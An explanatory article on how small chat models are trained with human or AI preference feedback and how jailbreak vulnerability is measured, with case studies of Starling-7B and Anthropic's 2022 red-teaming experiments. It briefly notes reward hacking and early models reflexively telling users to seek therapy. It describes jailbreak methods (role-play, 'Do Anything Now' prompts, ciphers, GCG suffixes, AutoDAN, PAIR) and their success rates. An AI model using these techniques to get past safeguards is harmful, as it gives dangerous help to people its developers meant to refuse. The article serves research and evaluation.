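# Why small chat models trained to be helpful and harmless can still be jailbroken, and how the weakness is measured

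## How small chat models are trained, and what a jailbreak is

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to reply to messages. Small ones have up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets). They run on a single graphics card or a good laptop, and developers usually let anyone download them. Many developers also train these models on preferences, which they collect by having a person or another AI pick the better of two replies. The aim is a model that helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones.

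A chat model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply with it in another. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) gave Alibaba's Qwen 7B Chat 200 harmful requests. The model complied with 7% of them when they were worded plainly, and with 58% when a second language model repeatedly reworded them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets harmful help from a model that would refuse the plain request. The model's training data partly explains the gap between the two rates, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured.

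### From raw text to a preferred reply

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. For example, it may continue a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

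Suppose a user asks how to read a neighbour's messages over her wifi without her noticing. A base model might continue with another forum post, a scolding or a set of instructions, since the internet contains all of these. Pretraining doesn't mark any of these continuations as worse than the others.

The next stages come from a method developed at OpenAI, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant. The method mattered a good deal for small models, since labelers preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

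The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example conversations, about 13,000 prompts in OpenAI's case, and continues next-token training on them, usually scoring only the model's predictions of the reply. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and where a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) applies. If the examples include a polite refusal of a request like the wifi one, the model learns to imitate it.

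Then come the preferences. The developer samples two replies to the wifi question from the SFT model. Reply A declines and suggests talking to the neighbour. Reply B agrees and starts listing software. A labeler picks A. The record now consists of a prompt x, a chosen reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r, and tens of thousands of such records go into training a reward model. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer changed, so that it puts out a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a reply. Training fits the numbers to the labelers' choices through the formula

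P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of −0.5, the difference is 2, and the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a labeler prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.13. If the two scores had been swapped, the loss would have been 2.13, and the weights would have changed much more.

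OpenAI's labelers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from noisy data. When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, although they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Reply B might well have won under the training instructions. What a preference-trained model refuses therefore depends on the instructions its labelers received.

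In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper, the model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards replies that score well. The objective is to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over replies, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and replies y that π writes to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the replies π writes, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains that without the penalty, the model can drift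 into odd or low-quality language that the reward model scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking.

Some arithmetic shows the trade. Suppose that A and B are the only possible replies and that the reference model writes A 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. A model that writes A 95% of the time averages 1.4, at a divergence of about 0.33. With β at 0.1 the penalty comes to 0.03, and the move is clearly worth it. With β at 5 the penalty is about 1.7, the total turns negative, and training settles closer to the starting point. (The objective also has an exact solution, which multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward.)

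The average in the objective covers only the training prompts. Suppose a user puts the wifi question inside a scene from a film script. Unless the training set contains prompts of that kind, the reward model has never scored a reply to one, and whether the chat model refuses depends on how well it generalises from the plain question. Lambert reports that RLHF generalises across domains much better than SFT alone, but that comparison doesn't measure how well either method works when someone searches for prompts where generalisation fails.

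### AI feedback and direct preference optimisation

Few developers of small models can pay for human comparisons on this scale. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeler with a language model, which reads the wifi question, both replies and some written guidance, then picks one of the replies. The rest of the procedure is the same.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the preference pairs and the reference model but drops the separate reward model and the sampling of new replies. It adjusts the weights to minimise

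−log σ( β log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] ).

The first term measures how much more probable the refusal has become relative to the reference model, and the second does the same for the list of software. The loss falls as the gap between them widens. Lambert derives this loss from the RLHF objective, so DPO is a simpler way to pursue the same goal. The gap can widen even while both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. This may matter for safety, because some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to behaviour that neither reply represents. It is unclear how much harm this does in practice. It is also not settled whether DPO or reinforcement learning gives the safer model, according to Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities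 in Large Language Models*.

Where the pairs come from probably matters more than the algorithm. For two recent families of open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the developers took the chosen replies from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. A model trained on such pairs learns to answer like the stronger of the two. It learns to refuse the wifi question only if the question is in the set and the stronger model refused it.

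### What counts as a jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences. The attacker starts from a harmful prompt P_harm that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation T to get a new prompt, P_j = T(P_harm). The attack succeeds if the model's response to P_j fulfils the intent of P_harm. A judge should compare the response with the original prompt, since the transformed one may hide what the attacker wanted.

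The definition assumes that the model would have refused a direct request. If it answers the wifi question when asked outright, there is no safeguard to get around, so most tests include the direct request as a baseline. The definition also limits the attacker to prompts. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training (fine-tuning), or write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue from there (prefilling). Xu and colleagues leave both out of their threat model because they want to study weaknesses in the model's own behaviour.

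Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who the attacker is and what is harmed. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is the person whose assistant follows them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to violate the developer's policy on harmful content. The two can overlap, since planted text may contain a jailbreak.

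Anyone who has downloaded a small model can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, which is easier than jailbreaking it. Jailbreaks therefore matter most when someone else runs the model, for instance in a customer-service tool, and the public can only type messages to it. Published weights still help an attacker in that case, because he can develop a prompt on a private copy first.

### Families of attack

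Many jailbreaks use only ordinary language. In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. The "Do Anything Now" prompts that circulated among ChatGPT users are the best-known case. Hypothetical framing presents the request as part of a story, an exam question or a thought experiment. Persuasion gives the model reasons to comply, such as an appeal to authority or a claim that the answer will prevent harm. Other attacks put the request into a cipher, or translate it into a language that the model understands well enough to answer but had little safety training in. All of these are black-box attacks, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

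Automated attacks search for a working prompt instead of having a person write it. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a suffix, usually gibberish, to the request and keeps swapping the suffix's tokens to raise the probability that the reply begins with a particular phrase of agreement. It is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients. It is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics card for one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model. A variant optimises one suffix against several open models at once and then tries it on others. AutoDAN starts with jailbreaks written by people and uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and alter the ones that work best, so its prompts read more like normal text. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is a black-box attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly,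 based on the target's responses.

How far these differ in strength shows in the results of Mazeika and colleagues for three small models on the same 200 requests.

| Attack | Qwen 7B Chat | Baichuan 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7.0% | 14.0% | 46.0% |
| Persuasion | 10.3% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 28.4% | 31.2% | 71.1% |
| PAIR | 58.0% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
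| AutoDAN | 62.5% | 74.5% | 93.0% |
| GCG | 79.5% | 80.5% | 88.0% |

Persuasion succeeded less often against Mistral than asking directly. This may be due more to the test than to the method, because the rewriting model from the original persuasion study was not public and the testers used a substitute. They also replaced the closed models that some other attacks rely on with a cheaper open one. Rates like these are best read as results for one version of an attack.

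Small size alone does not explain the results in the table. Within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter chat model complied with 8.5% of the direct requests and 54.5% of those that PAIR had reworked, much like the 7-billion-parameter version. Robustness differed far more between families, which suggests that it depends on the training data and procedure.

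### Training against attacks, and how much of it

Adversarial training means training a model to refuse prompts designed to get around its refusals. When a developer writes that a model was "not explicitly trained against adversarial prompts", this most naturally means that any harmful requests in its training were stated plainly, not disguised.

In practice, the amount of safety training varies between models. Mistral's developers took no specific safety measures with the model in the table, but it still refused about half of the direct requests. The developers of Koala, an early chat model, included some adversarial prompts from public datasets. Baichuan 2's developers used red teaming and reinforcement learning with a reward model for harmlessness. In red teaming, people attack a model to find its weak points. Meta put its Llama 2 Chat models through several rounds of manual red teaming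 and trained them on the results. A developer can go further and run an automated attack during training, so that each batch contains prompts tuned to the current model. Training on a fixed collection of attacks is weaker because the collection does not adapt as the model changes.

Knowing only that a model had safety training is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. Baichuan 2 7B had a good deal of safety training, yet the GCG attack still succeeded on 80.5% of requests, close to its rate on Mistral. Judging a claim about adversarial training requires knowing which attacks the developer trained on and which ones the testers tried.

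### The attack success rate and its judges

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a harmful behaviour y, an attack g and a model f, as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c( f_T(x_i), y ).

The attack produces N prompts x_1 to x_N, the model answers each with T tokens, and the judge c returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Averaging over behaviours gives the success rate for the whole test set. The testers used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so each prompt got one fixed answer. A best-of-K rate, where K answers are drawn for each request and the attack succeeds if any of them is harmful, can only be the same or higher.

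The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends even on T, the length of the answer in tokens. With the keyword judges common in earlier work, changing T changed the ASR by up to 30%, and papers had not agreed on a value. HarmBench fixes T at 512. Despite these problems, 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed assessed attacks by success rate alone.

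Three kinds of judge are common. The first is keyword matching, which searches for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. The second is a classifier trained on labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on verdicts from GPT-4. The third is a general language model that is given a scoring guide and asked for a verdict or a grade. On HarmBench's validation examples, automatic judges agreed with human labels 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge.

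Jailbreak tests also need a definition of success. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt to fulfill the request, so malicious code counts even if it does not run. This separates a model's willingness to comply from its ability to do so, which is sensible when testing safeguards, especially for small models that may comply but get the details wrong. A high attack success rate (ASR) therefore does not measure how dangerous the answers are.

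### The common test sets

AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues published with GCG in 2023, lists 520 short harmful instructions, many of them near-duplicates. Mazeika and colleagues merged the rewordings and counted 58 distinct behaviours, so a success rate on AdvBench covers fewer behaviours than the number of instructions suggests.

HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 standard requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 contextual ones that come with a passage of background, and 110 that involve an image. It reserves 100 for developing attacks and defences and 410 for testing. The first evaluation ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. The contextual requests are meant to be ones where a model can provide help that a search engine can't. One tester searched Google for 20 sampled behaviours from each of several sets, and could satisfy half of those from AdvBench and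 none of the contextual ones. Models also comply with contextual requests more readily. When asked directly, without a jailbreak, Qwen 7B Chat complied with 7% of the standard requests and 34% of the contextual ones.

StrongREJECT, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2024), addresses replies that sound compliant but contain nothing useful. It has 313 questions and a scoring guide, which a judge uses to record whether the model refused and to grade how specific and convincing the answer is. JailbreakBench, by Patrick Chao and colleagues (2024), pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. Because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful behaviours, the harmless ones test for over-refusal, the refusal of innocent requests that resemble harmful ones.

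## Starling-7B, a model released with a warning about jailbreaks

In November 2023 a group at the University of California, Berkeley released Starling-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, under the title "Improving LLM Helpfulness & Harmlessness with RLAIF". The group warned that the model was vulnerable to jailbreaks because they had not explicitly trained it to resist them. Mazeika and colleagues later included Starling in HarmBench, and their results suggest that the warning understated the problem, since Starling also complied with more than half of the undisguised harmful requests.

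### From Mistral to Starling

*Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, the model card by Zhu, Frick and colleagues on the download site Hugging Face, describes how Starling-7B was built from two earlier models. The French company Mistral pretrained the base model, Mistral-7B. The developers of OpenChat turned it into a chat model, OpenChat 3.5, and the Berkeley group trained that further with AI feedback to produce Starling-7B.

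*OpenChat* (2023) describes C-RLFT, the method used in the middle step, and applies it to an earlier model with 13 billion parameters. The method trains a model on conversations of mixed quality, in this case ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. According to Mazeika and colleagues, OpenChat's developers took no specific safety measures, although their model does refuse the most egregious direct requests. It presumably learned this from ChatGPT's refusals in the shared conversations. Any deliberate training for harmlessness therefore had to come in the last step.

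For that step the group built a preference dataset called Nectar. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven replies each, written by models that include GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B-instruct and Llama2-7B. GPT-4 ranked the replies. It tends to favour the first and second replies it is shown, so the group devised a procedure to counteract this. Each ranking of seven replies yields 21 pairwise comparisons, so the 3.8 million comparisons that the group advertised come from 183,000 rankings, not from 3.8 million separate judgements.

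*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) counts Nectar among the first large datasets to rank more than two responses to each prompt. Such a ranking can carry more information than a choice between two responses. For the question about reading a neighbour's messages, GPT-4 might rank a refusal with useful advice above a curt refusal, and both above a list of software. A model could learn from this ranking both whether to refuse and how to refuse helpfully.

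As Zhu, Frick and colleagues explain in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, they made the reward model from Llama 2 7B Chat and fitted its scores to whole rankings. The standard formula for this gives the probability of the order y_1, y_2, … y_7 as

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 ≻ … ≻ y_7) = ∏ₖ [ exp r(x, y_k) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp r(x, y_j) ].

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of seven replies as a series of choices, first the best of the seven, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. With two replies, it reduces to the pairwise formula used to train an ordinary reward model. If three replies score 1.5, 0 and −0.5, the probability of ranking them in that order is about 0.74 × 0.62, or 0.46.

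The group wanted the reward model to give the highest scores to replies that are "more helpful and less harmful". They also cautioned that it probably shares GPT-4's biases, including one toward longer replies. Refusals are usually short, so this bias may have lowered their scores.

### Training with APA

The final stage used advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), an algorithm that Zhu, Sharma and colleagues had proposed some months earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023). APA processes a reply one token at a time. The state s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The advantage Adv(s, a) is how much more reward the finished reply is expected to earn if the next token is a, compared with the model's average choice at that point.

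As in other forms of RLHF, the aim is to gain reward without moving far from the initial model, which in this case is OpenChat 3.5. For a given state, the best trade between the two is

π*(a|s) = π_init(a|s) · exp( Adv(s, a) / λ ) / Z(s),

where λ sets the cost of moving away and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. APA approximates Z(s) as 1 and trains the model towards this target by minimising the average of

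( log π(a|s) − Adv(s, a)/λ − log π_init(a|s) )².

Suppose OpenChat begins its reply to the wifi question with the first word of a refusal 20% of the time. If that word has an advantage of 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the target probability is 0.2 × e, or about 54%. If the advantage is zero, the target stays at 20%.

Zhu and colleagues compared APA with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. APA achieved more reward from the same number of samples and was less prone to sudden drops in performance. This helps when training a small model on a limited budget, but it has no direct bearing on jailbreaks. Like the RLHF objective, APA's loss covers only the training prompts, so Starling's responses to disguised requests depend on generalisation and on behaviour inherited from OpenChat.

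### What the scores measure

The model card compares Starling with OpenChat 3.5 on three tests.

| Test | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (grade out of 10) | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) | 88.51 | 91.99 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 64.3 | 63.9 |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers in short conversations. In AlpacaEval, an automatic judge, here also GPT-4, compares the model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores rose and the MMLU score fell slightly, which fits the group's view that the training mainly improved style.

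GPT-4 ranked the replies in Nectar and also judged the answers in the two tests where Starling-7B's scores improved, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to GPT-4's preferences. The group acknowledged this, and in a passage that The Decoder quotes, they describe GPT-4's preferences as the "gold reward model" and suggest adding high-quality human responses to the data.

In the same passage they write that the training improved "aspects of helpfulness and safety", and cite MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as evidence. Neither test supports the claim about safety. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced MT-Bench, says that it "largely neglects safety". The documentation for *AlpacaEval* lists as a limitation that the test does not measure the risks a model could cause. The group also put Starling on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare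 replies from two models and vote for the better one. The rankings in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) also cover helpfulness but not safety.

A model can score well on such tests and still have weak refusals. Llama 2 70B Chat scores 6.86 on MT-Bench, according to the model card, which is more than a point below Starling, but it complied with 2.8% of direct requests on HarmBench.

### The warning and where it appears

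The Decoder reports the warning alongside other limitations of Starling, such as trouble with mathematics and a tendency to make things up. The group's explanation, that it had not explicitly trained the model to resist jailbreaks, is plausible. But the warning as reported includes no rates, no specific attacks, and no information on how the model handles a plain harmful request.

The model card doesn't include the warning. Zhu and colleagues ask users to follow the exact chat template, since performance drops otherwise. They also mention that the output is occasionally verbose and that the licence covers only non-commercial use. The card refers readers to the group's blog post for more detail, but someone who downloads the weights straight from the card may not read the post.

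Users could also get Starling through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The readme there credits Zhu, Frick and colleagues and cautions only that the model needs further human evaluation. Starling's Hugging Face page lists 10 models that others fine-tuned from it, 19 merged with it and 17 compressed versions. The model card on that page doesn't include the jailbreak warning, so anyone who relied on the card alone to make one of these models would have had no warning to pass on.

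### Starling on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues tested Starling on all 400 of HarmBench's text requests. Their overall results appear below, with those for a later release of OpenChat 3.5 and for Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's model of the same size. The TAP attack works like PAIR but explores several lines of rewording at once, in a tree.

| Attack (% of requests, all text behaviours) | Starling 7B | OpenChat 3.5 1210 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
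|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.0 | 46.0 | 0.8 |
| Persuasion | 31.9 | 26.9 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 58.3 | 52.5 | 9.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 60.2 | 51.3 | 0.8 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 66.3 | 32.5 |
| TAP | 68.5 | 63.5 | 9.3 |
| AutoDAN | 74.0 | 73.5 | 0.5 |

These rates are not comparable with HarmBench results for the 200 standard requests alone, because a quarter of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text. For those, an attack counts as successful only if the reply contains the text, which small models can rarely reproduce. An attack that worked on all the other requests would score only a little over 75%, close to AutoDAN's 74% against Starling.

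Starling complied with 228 of the 400 requests when asked directly. Human-written jailbreaks raised the rate by only three percentage points, and five of the fifteen attacks in the full results, including persuasion, got less compliance than asking directly. This is partly because there was little room to raise the rate. If nearly all of the copyright requests failed regardless of the attack, Starling refused roughly 80 of the other 300 when asked directly, and perhaps a dozen under AutoDAN.

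The group's warning was correct in that a strong attack overcame most of Starling's refusals. But Starling complied with 57% of these requests without any jailbreak. A company planning to use Starling in a public chatbot would have needed to know that figure before any results about attacks.

Llama 2 7B Chat complied with about three of the 400 direct requests and with 130 under GCG, so a warning that it was "vulnerable to jailbreaks" would also have been true. Meta's red teaming of Llama 2 Chat probably explains much of the difference between it and Starling, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two models also had different pretraining and chat data. Starling's reward model started out as a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat, but it only scored replies, which doesn't directly pass on Llama's refusals.

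### Did the feedback training make Starling less safe?

Starling had a higher attack success rate than the OpenChat model on direct requests and on every attack except GCG, where the two were almost level. For direct requests, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 44 requests. Starling's higher rates may mean that the AI feedback weakened OpenChat's refusals.

The data don't settle this, because the testers used OpenChat 3.5 1210, a later release than the one Starling started from. Its developers may have changed the training in ways that affected refusals. The original OpenChat 3.5 could have been more compliant than Starling, in which case the feedback would have helped. What the comparison does show is that Starling, after training meant to reduce harm, was no more robust overall than a close relative with no specific safety training. Finding the effect of the feedback itself would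 take a run of the same requests on the original OpenChat 3.5. (Mazeika and colleagues also give Llama 2 as the base of OpenChat 3.5 1210, whereas Starling's card gives Mistral for the original release. *OpenChat* did use Llama 2 for its earlier 13-billion-parameter model, which may be the source of the confusion.)

The average doesn't show how results differed by type of harm. Leaving copyright aside, the attacks succeeded most often against Starling on requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Against the Llama 2 and GPT models, they succeeded most often on requests for misinformation.

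### Whether anyone measured harmlessness

The release's title mentions harmlessness, but the scores on the model card don't measure it. *RewardBench* (2024) later tested Starling's reward model by giving it pairs of replies and counting how often it scored the better one higher. The reward model averaged 85.8% in the safety category. It preferred a refusal for 87% of dangerous requests and 99% of offensive ones, but for only 56.6% of another set of questions that a model should decline, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

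The reward model thus usually favoured refusing, yet the chat model trained with it complied with most of HarmBench's direct requests. One possible reason is that Nectar contains too few harmful prompts for this preference to have much effect. It probably contains some, because the card's acknowledgements list Anthropic among the providers of data and models, and Anthropic's public preference data includes harmful requests. The penalty for moving away from OpenChat may also have limited how much training changed the model's responses to such requests. And a reward model that can pick the better of two finished replies may still give a weak or misleading signal on the replies the chat model writes during training.

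*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence on Nectar. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of Tülu 2 13B, a chat model built on Llama 2, on each of 14 preference datasets. Their safety score combines ToxiGen, which tests for toxic statements about groups of people, with XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and still answers safe ones that look similar. Nectar raised the score from 91.8 to 93.1, as did Anthropic's human preference data. Votes from Chatbot Arena lowered it to 67.3 with the 2023 data and 58.1 with the 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic replies.

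So GPT-4's rankings at least did not make a model that already refused well less safe. Tülu had little room to improve, though, because SFT had already raised its score from 32.7 to 91.8. Neither benchmark tests jailbreaks, and the rankings could have affected a model as compliant as OpenChat differently. Still, if Nectar changes refusals as little as this result suggests, Starling probably got most of its behaviour on harmful requests from OpenChat.

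## Anthropic's helpful and harmless models of 2022

The aim in Starling's title, a model that is both helpful and harmless, comes from Anthropic, which later released the Claude models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how such assistants were trained on two sets of human preferences. For one set, people deliberately tried to provoke the model. Their training therefore included some attacks, but only of certain kinds.

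### Two sets of preferences

Crowdworkers in the United States chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or help with writing, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to get the model to use toxic language or to help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply was treated as the better one in training.

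For example, a worker who asked how to read a neighbour's messages would pick a reply listing software for doing so over a refusal. The reward model would be trained to score the refusal higher, but the conversation would continue from the list.

Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what counted as "harmful." They chose workers by spot-checking their writing, not their choices between replies. The researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

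The data came in three batches, each from a different kind of model.

| Model the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model without preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same, with a reward model choosing among its replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

The first model had only learned to imitate its own behaviour under a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless example conversations.

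In the RLHF stage, the chat model was trained on 137,000 prompts from the conversations and 369,000 that a language model had generated to imitate good human queries. Bai and colleagues set the weight on the divergence penalty, the β of the RLHF objective, to 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was below 0.1, which is about enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. The reward model therefore had far more influence than the penalty on what the chat model learned to refuse.

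### How the two aims conflict

Bai and colleagues measured the tension between the aims by training reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so it had learned something close to the opposite preference. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data presumably scores the list of software above the refusal, because the list answers the question.

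Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on both, and larger models handled the combination better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for the one with 52 billion.

The chat models showed the same conflict. Many early versions told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to refusals being easy to learn, since a model only has to recognise a harmful request and say that it can't answer. The data also contained few examples of better responses, because workers always continued from the worse reply. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using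 a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF, and advised others to have workers pick the best reply instead.

This way of learning to refuse may leave models vulnerable to jailbreaks. If a model refuses mainly because it recognises a type of request, it may follow its training to be helpful when the request is disguised well enough that it doesn't recognise it. A 2023 study of jailbreaks examined this possibility in detail.

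Almost all the feedback concerned replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were less reliable on the different replies that small models write. Small reward models were also easier to exploit than large ones. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting the data in half, fitting a reward model to each half, training a chat model against one and scoring it with both. The two scores were similar at first, then diverged as the chat model learned to raise the first score in ways that did not raise the second equally. RLHF also cost models with less than about 10 billion parameters some of their ability on standard tests, although crowdworkers still preferred the RLHF versions of even much smaller models.

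Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human feedback for helpfulness but replaced it with AI feedback for harmlessness. This was an early form of RLAIF, the method later used to train Starling.

### An experiment with 39,000 attacks

Anthropic also measured how well the training withstood attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say something harmful. Each attempt was a conversation on one topic, usually of one to four turns, and the workers didn't know which model they were talking to. They saw two replies at every turn, which gave them two chances to get a harmful one.

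The assistant came in three sizes and four versions. The plain version was a base model with one example conversation in its prompt. The prompted version had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. In the rejection-sampling version, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model picked the two least harmful to show the worker. The fourth version was trained with RLHF against a reward model of the same size. The table gives the number of attacks on each.

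| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The large prompted model received the most attacks because Ganguli and colleagues used those conversations to train the harmlessness reward models.

The workers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. A reward model also scored every reply, and the lowest score in a conversation was used for the whole conversation. By the reward model's scores, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. This is the experiment's best-known result, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

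The reward model's scores are weaker evidence because RLHF trains a model to raise them. Some of the trend may come from larger models being better at getting high scores from it. The workers' ratings are also noisy, which could hide a real trend. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

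If the trend is real, RLHF protected the 2.7-billion-parameter model less than the 52-billion one. Rejection sampling was the hardest version to attack at every size, though at 52 billion parameters RLHF matched it on the reward model's scores. So even the smallest reward model could pick out less harmful replies, but the smallest chat model apparently learned only part of what its reward model could detect. But rejection sampling had 16 tries per turn, and its replies tended to be evasive. The experiment also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training small models with feedback on large models' replies. Later tests of 63 small models give more direct evidence on size.

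The prompted version was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same kind of prompt had made models less toxic in their earlier tests. Those tests used a fixed list of prompts, which may have been less adversarial than a person who can respond to what the model says.

### What kinds of attack the models had seen

These models had tens of thousands of examples of adversarial training if the term covers any prompt written to provoke harm, but very few if it covers only prompts built to defeat the model's refusals. This is because workers produced 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons by provoking a model without preference training, and none of the comparisons came from the RLHF models.

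People wrote all of the attacks by hand. Ganguli and colleagues treat adversarial inputs found by machine learning as a different kind of attack because they often look arbitrary and unintelligible. That description would fit many of the suffixes that GCG produced a year later. The types of attack they report include no ciphers or automated rewording. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained on some Python. The attacks were also less varied because about 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, and some reused a template, asking for one insulting term after another.

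Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character. The publicly released data contains no role-play attacks of this type, so anyone who trained a model on it had no examples of them.

Bai and colleagues wrote that they had studied average behaviour and left the worst case to later work. They also tested one defence that doesn't depend on refusals, a detector that flags prompts whose activations inside the model differ from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Given one harmful and one ordinary prompt, the best version built without harmful examples scored the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time. A detector given ten harmful examples to learn from reached 94%. The harmful prompts came from the crowdworkers' conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would catch a disguised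 request.

### What the public dataset teaches

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that other developers have trained more than 200 models on the preference data Anthropic published. The paper's audit found that about 73% of the data consists of helpfulness conversations. The rest contains provocations about racist language, theft, drugs, violence, privacy and other subjects. Some of these are harmless, such as a question about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

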